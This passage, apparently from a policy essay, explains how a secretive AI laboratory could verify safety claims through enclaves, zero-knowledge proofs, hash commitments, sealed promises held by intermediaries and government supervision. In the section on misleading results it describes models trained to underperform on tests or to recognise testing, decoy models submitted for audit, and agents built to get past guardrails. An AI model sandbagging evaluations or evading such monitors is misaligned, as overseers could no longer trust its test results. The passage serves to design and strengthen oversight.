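An inspector could in principle check each of these without learning how the laboratory trains its models, and managed access would be a good way to do it. If the laboratory would not let the inspector read its training code, it would have to offer something else, such as repeating a randomly chosen part of the training on a sealed machine. The declarations themselves could also stay confidential. In the prototype described in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a country locks in its warhead records without revealing them and later proves that they comply with a treaty.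 A laboratory might do the same with its list of models, although the method would not reveal a model left off the list.

Studies differ on how close such checks are. Baker thought in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already overcome. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. In the meantime, a cruder option is to give inspectors more access, though a secretive laboratory would like this least. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify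 International Agreements About AI Development* that such access, for example through physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

Even perfect checks of the declared facts would not establish claim A. Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge that confirming a score is below some level does not show that the level was the right one. Small measurement errors also matter. If the power readings are accurate to within 5 per cent, 1,000 of the 20,000 chips could be working on something else. That may be tolerable for an ordinary developer, but if the laboratory's secret is a method that needs a tenth of the usual computing, those chips could do the work of 10,000. SSI hopes for this kind of advance in learning efficiency. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that such gains could let a developer reach a forbidden capability while staying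 within a limit on computing.

Daley, a computer scientist, also doubts that disclosing only narrow facts protects the rest. A series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs big experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite pictures and hiring data. If the laboratory responds by reporting less, outsiders become less certain and ask for more. He proposes monitoring systems that let the inspected party verify what the systems collected, kept and passed on, which would extend certification from one device to a whole monitoring system.

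The secret laboratory would probably accept all this more readily if its rivals did too. Countries without nuclear weapons once worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear powers eased that worry by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

The two sides would still have to agree on how much doubt to accept, and they cannot settle that by measurement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley points out, both numbers were political judgements about tolerable risk. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the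 treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

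## Proving test results with cryptography and secure hardware

An information barrier for claim A would be a sealed computer that tests the secret laboratory's model and releases only the result. Engineers can now build a modest version, and cryptographers are working on a method that doesn't need one. Both approaches start with a simple tool that shows whether a laboratory has swapped one file for another.

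### Fixing a secret file with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash or reconstruct a file from its hash.

A cryptographic hash lets a laboratory commit to a file without showing it. Suppose a laboratory publishes the hash of its model's weights in March and lets an auditor examine a file in June. The auditor hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash. If they differ, the laboratory has given the auditor a different file.

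A hash hides a file's contents only if they are hard to guess. If a secret file held just the word "pass" or "fail", an outsider could hash both words and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. This is unnecessary for a private model's weights, because billions of unknown values are already hard to guess.

The laboratory could still commit to a weak model or to random numbers, and nobody could tell from the hash. Someone also has to hash the file used in the test, which is difficult if the laboratory won't let any outsider hold its weights.

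### Testing inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that can prove which program it ran while hiding the data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements, and publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature is genuine. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it.

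An outsider checks the program through remote attestation. As the software loads, the chip hashes each layer and signs the hashes. The outsider sends a random number that the signed report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. She then compares the hashes with those she computed from the published source code. If they match, she knows which program is running, and she can send it data that only this enclave can decrypt.

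She still has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its secret keys could sign false reports. She also has to read the program, or rely on someone who has, because the attestation would correctly identify the program even if it copied all her data to the machine's owner.

### Replacing the hardware with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, as the neutron test does for warheads. For computer programs, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement as

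*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *x* is the public input, *y* the public output, *w* a secret, and *C* the computation broken down into additions and multiplications. A laboratory could prove that it knows weights *w* with which its model turns question *x* into answer *y*, and that these are the weights it committed to earlier.

Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 4,000 rows and columns, multiply to give *P*. Recomputing *P* the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Pr*, which takes only 48 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near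 two billion, a false product has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing.

In this simple version, the verifier sees the matrices. In a real zero-knowledge system, the prover commits to them and answers random questions about them in disguised form. The system uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs to handle steps other than addition and multiplication. Nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer, but producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model.

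### One test from committed model to published score

Suppose the secret laboratory wants to support claim A, and an evaluator has 200 private hacking tasks. With an enclave, the test could go like this:

1. The laboratory publishes a hash of its model, including the tools and settings that the model runs with. The evaluator publishes a hash of its tasks and scoring program.
2. A cloud company starts an enclave running an open-source control program. The laboratory and the evaluator each check the attestation report.
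3. Both send their files in encrypted form. The control program hashes what arrives and stops if a hash doesn't match the published one.
4. The model attempts the tasks in a closed-off part of the enclave with no outside connection, and the scoring program counts its successes.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the three hashes (model, tasks and control program) to the score, say 3 out of 200. The enclave releases the statement and shuts down, which erases its memory.

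| Party | What it learns | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The score, but not the tasks | The chip and the control program, to keep its weights secret |
| Evaluator | The score, but not the weights; also the model's answers, if the laboratory agrees | The chip and the control program, to keep its tasks secret; the laboratory, to supply its best model |
| Cloud company | That a job ran, how large it was and how long it took | Neither side's claims, since it doesn't use the result |
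| Public | The hashes and the score | The chip, the evaluator's choice of tasks, and the laboratory's word that this is its best model |

With a zero-knowledge proof, the laboratory would run the model on its own computers and publish the score with the proof. The laboratory would not have to share the model's weights, but it would see the evaluator's secret tasks and could train its next model to fail them.

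### The Cambridge prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind built at the University of Cambridge. Its protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the developer's model to save memory and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. In the second, an enclave runs the test and posts the signed result to a public log. In the third, people use the model through an enclave that checks whether it is the audited one.

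The system is designed to withstand attackers who can intercept and alter network traffic, and insiders with physical or administrator access to the machine. It does not protect against someone who blocks the service. Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype was Amazon.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversation. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times the $2.61 for the same number of processor cores without an enclave.

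Running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models, which costs $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for ordinary processors outside an enclave. Most of the difference in cost between the enclave and the GPU comes from Amazon's enclaves having no GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times with enclaves that have one. The money hardly matters for an occasional audit. Speed matters more, since 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours in the enclave and would take about eight minutes on the GPU.

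Compression is a bigger problem for claim A. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed version and use the full one. That may be acceptable for a test of politeness, but testing the compressed version for a dangerous capability would understate what the full model can do.

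### A Google model and prompts it had never seen

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, Brundage's auditing nonprofit, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context.

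The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports encrypted computing. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5 per cent, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it themselves. They found that the legal agreements and code review were now the slow part.

Code review is difficult because each side may want to hide part of its program as well as its data. The proposed solution is to let the hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A model's owner could then hide how the code combines ordinary mathematical operations, and the evaluator could still be confident that the code was not copying the evaluator's prompts. But in the pilot, Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to use only open-source components. AVERI accepted the test knowing that nobody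 outside Google could inspect all the code.

Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude against them. Here AVERI was keeping its prompts secret from Google, so it had to trust Google more than the method requires in principle. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. A secret laboratory could avoid the conflict of roles by renting a machine from a company with no stake in the result.

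Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the public learned nothing new about how safe Gemini is. The pilot did show that two organisations would trust an enclave with assets they wanted to protect. That is progress from a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. Larger models will need many enclaves working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

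### How fast zero-knowledge proofs have become

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed publishing benchmark results with zero-knowledge proofs, so that users could verify a developer's scores instead of trusting them. This was far too slow for large models, and some systems still are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives an average of 526 seconds to prove a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed another system at 388 seconds for a run of Llama-2-7B.

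FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, is far faster than an earlier system, VerInf. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it in about 17 seconds without a GPU. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens at its reported rate.

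Proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software. A company could not afford that for everything its model does, but it could for a test, since five million tokens would take one GPU about 13 hours. Other obstacles to proving a frontier model's test results are harder to overcome.

One limit is length. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while a model trying to break into a network may write hundreds of times as many, with each step depending on the earlier ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved a 16,384-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 398 seconds. About half of that work was attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones, and that half grows with the square of the length. If the same pattern held for a million tokens, the proof would take one GPU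 nearly nine days. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

Proofs also require exact arithmetic. Models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer processes together. A tiny difference can change one token and therefore everything after it. Developers of proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, which produces a slightly different model. In Solberg's system, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the converted model's top choice at every position. The laboratory would have to use the converted model in its daily work or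 persuade outsiders that the two models are equally dangerous.

FlashProve's limits may be the hardest obstacle for a company like SSI. The system hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and it works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses just part of the network. A laboratory with a new kind of model would have to build its own proof system and reveal the design it most wanted to protect.

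Proving how a laboratory trained its model is even harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a 512-token challenge takes up to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion parameters, while a frontier training run processes trillions of tokens.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

A developer that announces a "cryptographically verified safety test" could mean several things, and the tools support some of them much better than others.

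| Statement | Hash commitment | TEE with attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| This program ran | No | Yes, if the chip is sound | Yes |
| It ran on this model | No, though a hash identifies the model | Yes, if the program hashes the model it loads | Yes, if the proof refers to the committed weights |
| This is the model the laboratory uses | No | Only for work done in enclaves that check the model | Only for outputs that come with a proof |
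| The test measures safety | No | No | No |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI that helps judge funding applications. Attestation can certify that the right model processed the unaltered application, but not that the model judged it well.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an open-source guardrail in an enclave so that users could verify that it had screened a particular answer while the developer kept the agent private. A guardrail is software that screens what goes into and comes out of an AI agent. The setup slowed responses by about a third. In 210 simulated attacks, the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the signed report or the answer, and users' checks caught every attack.

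The attestation worked perfectly, but one of the guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. A user could therefore hold a valid proof that the guardrail had run and still receive content it should have stopped. A dishonest developer could also study the public code and design an agent to get past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

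### Genuine signatures on misleading results

A dishonest laboratory could attack the hardware. Researchers have found several weaknesses in commercial enclaves, and a laboratory that keeps the machine on its own premises has plenty of time to look for more. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on chips from different manufacturers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two kinds of chip has an independent 10 per cent chance of being secretly broken. The chance that a laboratory could forge the score on both is only 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights or the tasks is 19 per cent. Using both therefore makes the score more trustworthy but the weights and tasks less secure.

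A laboratory could cheat more easily by submitting a weak model as a decoy and keeping a stronger one for its researchers. The certificate would still be genuine, so an evaluator could not discover the deception by examining it.

The laboratory could also submit the right model after training it to do badly on tests. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. An enclave helps a little because it hides the test tasks from the laboratory, which then can't train the model on them. But the model may still recognize that it is being tested. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that making tests robust to such training is "a very difficult open problem". They think that secure hardware might one day verify that no such training took place,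 but that doing this without exposing the laboratory's methods would be hard.

If only a score leaves the enclave, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is pretending to be. The evaluator could elicit the model's abilities better if the laboratory let it read the answers, as AVERI did, and try different prompts and tools inside the enclave. The laboratory would have to accept that the evaluator would learn more about what the model can do.

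### Binding the tested model to the one in use

A decoy model works only if nobody compares it with the model the laboratory uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that workshop participants were particularly interested in proving which version of a model is running, and describes this as technically tractable and commercially useful. Developers also want this proof because it would help them notice if an insider or an intruder had tampered with a model.

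In the third stage of Attestable Audits, the enclave fetches the published audit result and hashes the model it has loaded before answering any questions. If the hash doesn't match the one in the audit result, the enclave stops. Otherwise, the chip signs every answer together with the audit score. A secret laboratory has no customers to check these signatures, but it could run its internal models the same way and let an auditor check a sample.

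If a model is too large for an enclave, the auditor can check its computation in pieces. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for cloud customers. The model runs at nearly full speed on ordinary chips while the provider records hashes of its intermediate results. The customer later picks some pieces of the computation, and an enclave recomputes them using the committed weights. Checking a sample would also suit zero-knowledge proofs, once they can handle the laboratory's models. With FlashProve's overhead of about 72 times, proving one request in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

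Spot checks can detect even infrequent use of an undeclared model. If the laboratory's staff use one for 2 per cent of their requests, an auditor who checks 200 random requests has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that used it. But this works only if the list of requests is complete. The laboratory could run the undeclared model on a separate machine and leave those requests off the list.

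The auditor therefore also has to account for the laboratory's chips, by inspecting them or by building the check into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records what the chip does and can sign statements about it. The laboratory could then prove that none of its chips had run an unregistered model, without revealing what they had run. Nobody has built a production version yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect the first ones to be less secure than the full design.

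The hash would have to cover everything that affects the model's abilities, including its tools, instructions and filters. A model that learns as it works would need a new hash after every change to its weights. An enclave could repeat an automated test every night, which no human team could do, but the auditor would still have to decide how much the model may change before the latest result no longer applies.

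## Commitments held by a trusted intermediary

Secure chips and cryptography can show what a model did in a test, but claim C is a promise about the future, that the secret laboratory will stop if a named danger appears. An ordinary company could publish such a promise, but the secret laboratory may not want to, because publishing a precise promise would reveal the capability it expects to reach and the test for it. The laboratory could instead give the promise to a trusted intermediary, a party that both the laboratory and the public rely on to hold information or enforce a promise.

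### What a sealed promise needs

Suppose the laboratory promises to halt all training within 24 hours if any of its models completes more than 10 of an evaluator's 200 hacking tasks, and to resume only when the intermediary agrees. Outsiders who cannot read this promise can still rely on it if it meets five conditions:

1. The text is fixed. Publishing a hash of it is not enough, because the laboratory could publish hashes of two promises, one to stop and one to carry on, and later reveal whichever suited it. Someone has to hold the only valid copy.
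2. The trigger is observable. Anyone with the results can count completed tasks, but if the promise refers to "dangerous hacking ability", the laboratory can always argue that its model falls short.
3. Someone outside the laboratory is entitled to check. Otherwise the laboratory can avoid the trigger by not running the test.
4. A breach carries a penalty. Without one, the intermediary can only write the breach down in a file that nobody else may read.
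5. The laboratory cannot amend the promise alone. If it can, it may raise the limit from 10 tasks to 50 on the day a model completes its eleventh, and it will have kept its word.

A published promise can still be effective when some of the conditions in this list are missing, because readers notice when the text changes, journalists and former employees do some of the checking, and the threat of losing its reputation discourages the company from breaking its word. A sealed promise has none of these safeguards, so it is worthless if even one condition is missing.

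### Escrow, bonds, trustees and monitors

There are several ways to bring in an intermediary, and each leaves something out.

| Design | What the intermediary does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan in escrow | Holds the sealed text and releases it after an agreed event | Someone to check the trigger; a penalty before the damage is done |
| Forfeitable bond | Holds money or shares that the laboratory loses if it breaks its promise | Someone to establish that it did |
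| Trustee with power to halt work | Orders the laboratory to stop | A source of information that the laboratory does not control |
| Confidential monitor | Checks the laboratory's conduct and reports to a named party | A penalty, unless that party can impose one; news for the public |

Escrow is the cheapest of these. A law firm could hold the laboratory's plan, and after an accident a regulator could open it and compare it with what the laboratory did. But the firm knows nothing about the model, so it cannot tell anyone when the laboratory should stop.

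A bond supplies the penalty, but the sum needed may be enormous. So that the penalty grows with the laboratory's value, suppose the laboratory pledges a fraction *φ* of its own shares. Let the company be worth *W* if it stops and *kW* if it continues, and let *d* be the chance that the intermediary detects and punishes a breach. Continuing leaves the owners with (1 − *dφ*)*kW* on average, so stopping pays only if

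*dφ* > 1 − 1/*k*.

If continuing development would double the company's value, the owners would have to pledge more than half their shares for the bond to deter them, even if a breach were certain to be detected. If it would multiply the value by ten, they would have to pledge more than 90 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, pledging the whole company would only just offset the gain from doubling its value. A bond could therefore enforce modest promises, such as admitting an auditor on time, but would be unlikely to enforce a promise to stop on the verge of superintelligence. The intermediary should not receive the forfeited shares, because it would then profit from finding a breach.

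A trustee that can halt the work avoids this problem, because the laboratory cannot decide that the gain is worth the penalty. The trustee needs practical control as well as legal authority, for example by holding one of two digital keys that are both required to start a large training run. Otherwise it depends on the laboratory's staff to carry out its order.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, resembles such a trustee but has much weaker powers. Under the company's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Trust receives the company's risk reports, can demand an outside review of them and approves the reviewers. In most cases, though, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to proceed and then inform the Trust. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval only when its case for proceeding relies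 heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not demanded a review of the August 2026 report.

### The HSBC monitor

Confidential monitors have a longer history, and the one at HSBC left the public largely uninformed. In 2012 the bank's American arm signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back criminal charges while a company meets agreed conditions. An independent monitor had to report periodically on whether the bank was complying with the agreement and with anti-money-laundering laws (Mondaq, 2017).

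A member of the public asked the court to release the monitor's report. Judge John Gleeson agreed in January 2016, but the Justice Department and HSBC appealed, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report*. The appeals court sided with them in July 2017. It held that the report was not a "judicial document" because it was not relevant to anything the court had to decide, according to Justia's summary in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017).

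This arrangement was fairly strong for the prosecutors, who had a written agreement, a monitor with access to the bank, and criminal charges they could revive. Outsiders knew that a monitor existed but could not read his findings. If the charges were never revived, that might mean HSBC had reformed, or only that the prosecutors preferred not to go to trial.

A different agreement might have changed the outcome. Midpage's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) cites an earlier case about Erie County, New York, in which compliance reports counted as judicial documents because the settlement gave the court power to oversee the settlement. A secret laboratory and its monitor should specify in their contract what the public will be told, since nobody may be able to compel disclosure later.

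The contract could require the monitor to publish one sentence every quarter, stating that the promise is unchanged and that the laboratory has kept it. This sentence would be true whether the model had never reached the trigger or had reached it and the laboratory had stopped, so neither rivals nor the public would learn whether the capability exists. Keeping the public uninformed is a real drawback if hospitals or power companies need to prepare for the danger. But if the monitor did not publish the sentence, everyone would know that something was wrong.

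### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A public promise can still be nearly impossible to check. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence. Sutskever, who later founded SSI, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

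OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. They spoke anonymously, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. The shortfall is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

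OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources, this time for "safety measures". As reported, the new pledge covers whatever OpenAI counts as safety, whereas the original applied to one research problem and a stock of computing power fixed in July 2023. The reaffirmation also does not show how much computing power the Superalignment team received.

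One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, and offered several possible interpretations. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 identical chips by July 2023 (an invented figure).

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for the team in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 per cent a year | 500 | 500 |
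| 1 per cent for three years, then the rest | 100 | 1,700 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 per cent in its first year and still been on schedule. A promise gives the people who depend on it very little assurance if either 100 or 2,000 chips would satisfy it.

Before measuring anything, an intermediary would have had to settle the schedule, whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, and how many old chips equal a new one. Deciding which work counts would have been harder, since some safety research also improves the product. The intermediary could then have examined OpenAI's records of compute use and refused requests after each quarterly budget and published a single percentage. Publishing that figure would have disclosed nothing about the team's methods, and it could have exposed the shortfall by the end of 2023.

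The pledge also had no one to enforce it, because a team inside the company cannot easily hold its own management to a promise. According to Kahn's sources, the executives who refused the requests included the chief technology officer, and after Sutskever left, the team had no one with enough influence to argue for its share.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic once made a promise much like claim C. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not put those measures in place, it would have to pause. It dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

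Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them, and that the strictest requirements might be impossible to meet alone. It also argued in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second widened the exception. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about this than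 to keep a promise it would not follow.

They could reach that judgement because Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety policy online, so anyone can compare the two texts. Some people lost trust in the company's commitments as a result, which is a risk a company takes when it publishes a promise and later drops it. A laboratory that kept its policy secret could have deleted the same pledge and still claimed to have a strict safety policy.

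The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's own judgement. For example, if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed to contain the risk until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust. Three of the four revisions between April and July 2026 changed how the policy defines a dangerous capability. These changes may well have been improvements, but thezvi expects AI companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that they should honour the original threshold even then.

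A ban on all amendments would go too far, since a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A ban would also give the laboratory a strong reason to deny that its model had reached the threshold, a problem Williams and Freund saw in the old policy. The secret laboratory could instead let the intermediary decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and agree that any weaker wording needs the intermediary's consent and takes effect only after six months. The laboratory could then correct a bad rule, but not in time to loosen it for a model already in training.

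In late November 2026, Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did this without any pledge of the old kind, so a developer can evidently pause without having promised to, though it can also resume whenever it likes. Anthropic announced at the same time that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. An intermediary could check this rule with two dates, the end of training and the model's first research job, which makes the rule a much better candidate for a sealed promise than one about acceptable risk.

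### Scoring promises from public evidence

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. The researchers examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, and divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it complied, and 0 if they did not.

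The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues recognize that a company may guard its weights well but say nothing about it for security reasons, so a zero means they found no public proof, not that the company broke its promise.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of noncompliance when a compliant company would be more likely to publish proof. Suppose a reader thinks a company is 60 per cent likely to comply, and that compliant companies of its kind publish proof 60 per cent of the time, while noncompliant ones never can. A zero should lower the reader's estimate to about 38 per cent. But a secret laboratory publishes nothing whether it complies or not, so its zero should leave the estimate at 60 per cent.

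Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks, partly so that each company controlled its own score. OpenAI therefore received full credit for advancing safety research, even though Kahn's account of the Superalignment team had appeared seven months before the cut-off date. Some of the commitments would also require little of a secret laboratory. The one on outside testing covers major public releases, so a company that releases nothing can keep it without any outside testing.

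Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies report publicly on their progress after six months. For the secret laboratory, an intermediary could do the scoring from internal records and publish only the marks, though it would need to publish its criteria beforehand. The study's two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 marks even though they were working from public documents, and outsiders could not reopen a disagreement over records they are not allowed to see.

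## Attestations held by governments

An intermediary can do only what its contract with the laboratory allows, but a government can demand evidence the laboratory would rather not show, punish it for lying and, in some fields, order it to stop. The secret laboratory could therefore file its attestation with a public authority that keeps it confidential. The filing might contain test results for claim A (no dangerous capability), a log of failures for claim B (working controls), or the sealed promise to stop for claim C.

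An executive who knowingly lies to an American bank examiner commits a crime, whereas one who misleads a private auditor has usually broken a contract, and the auditor may be reluctant to sue a company whose cooperation it needs. If a company refuses to hand over a document, an auditor can report the refusal, but an authority with subpoena power can go to court to get the document.

The public gains much less from the arrangement. It may learn only that a filing exists, which is no evidence either way if safe and unsafe laboratories both have to file. People can still watch what the authority does next. Suppose a reader thinks a laboratory is 50 per cent likely to be safe, and the authority never acts against a safe one. If the authority publicly acts against 30 per cent of unsafe laboratories within a year, a year without action should raise the reader's confidence to about 59 per cent.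 If it acts against 90 per cent, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. (Both rates of action are invented.) The value of a secret filing to the public therefore depends heavily on how readily officials act on bad news.

### Examiners inside the bank

Bank supervision is the most developed system of this kind. Depositors cannot inspect a bank's loans or test its risk models, so government examiners do it for them. At the largest American banks, resident examiners have traditionally worked full time on the premises.

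The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each large bank in the group that Silicon Valley Bank joined in 2021. The team meets managers, reads internal risk reports and looks for early signs of trouble between formal examinations. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which supervisors ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. An authority that received filings from every AI laboratory could make similar comparisons and notice if one reported suspiciously few incidents, which an auditor who sees only one laboratory cannot do.

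When bank examiners find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". They also rate the bank, and a bad enough rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take enforcement action, although the first step may be an informal agreement that the public never sees.

Nearly all of this is confidential supervisory information, which the bank must keep secret too. Under the current rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, a bank generally needs permission to disclose an examination report or a letter from its supervisors, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms To Confidential Supervisory Information And FOIA Disclosure Rules*. Even a bank with excellent ratings cannot advertise them, so depositors can infer nothing from a bank's silence, and weaker banks face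 no pressure to disclose. In 2026 the OCC proposed letting banks share such information without permission with affiliates, possible merger partners and incoming executives, among others. Most of those recipients would have to keep it confidential, so ordinary depositors would be no better informed.

This secrecy makes sense because depositors who read that their bank had a poor rating might all withdraw their money at once and destroy a bank that could have recovered.

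### Silicon Valley Bank

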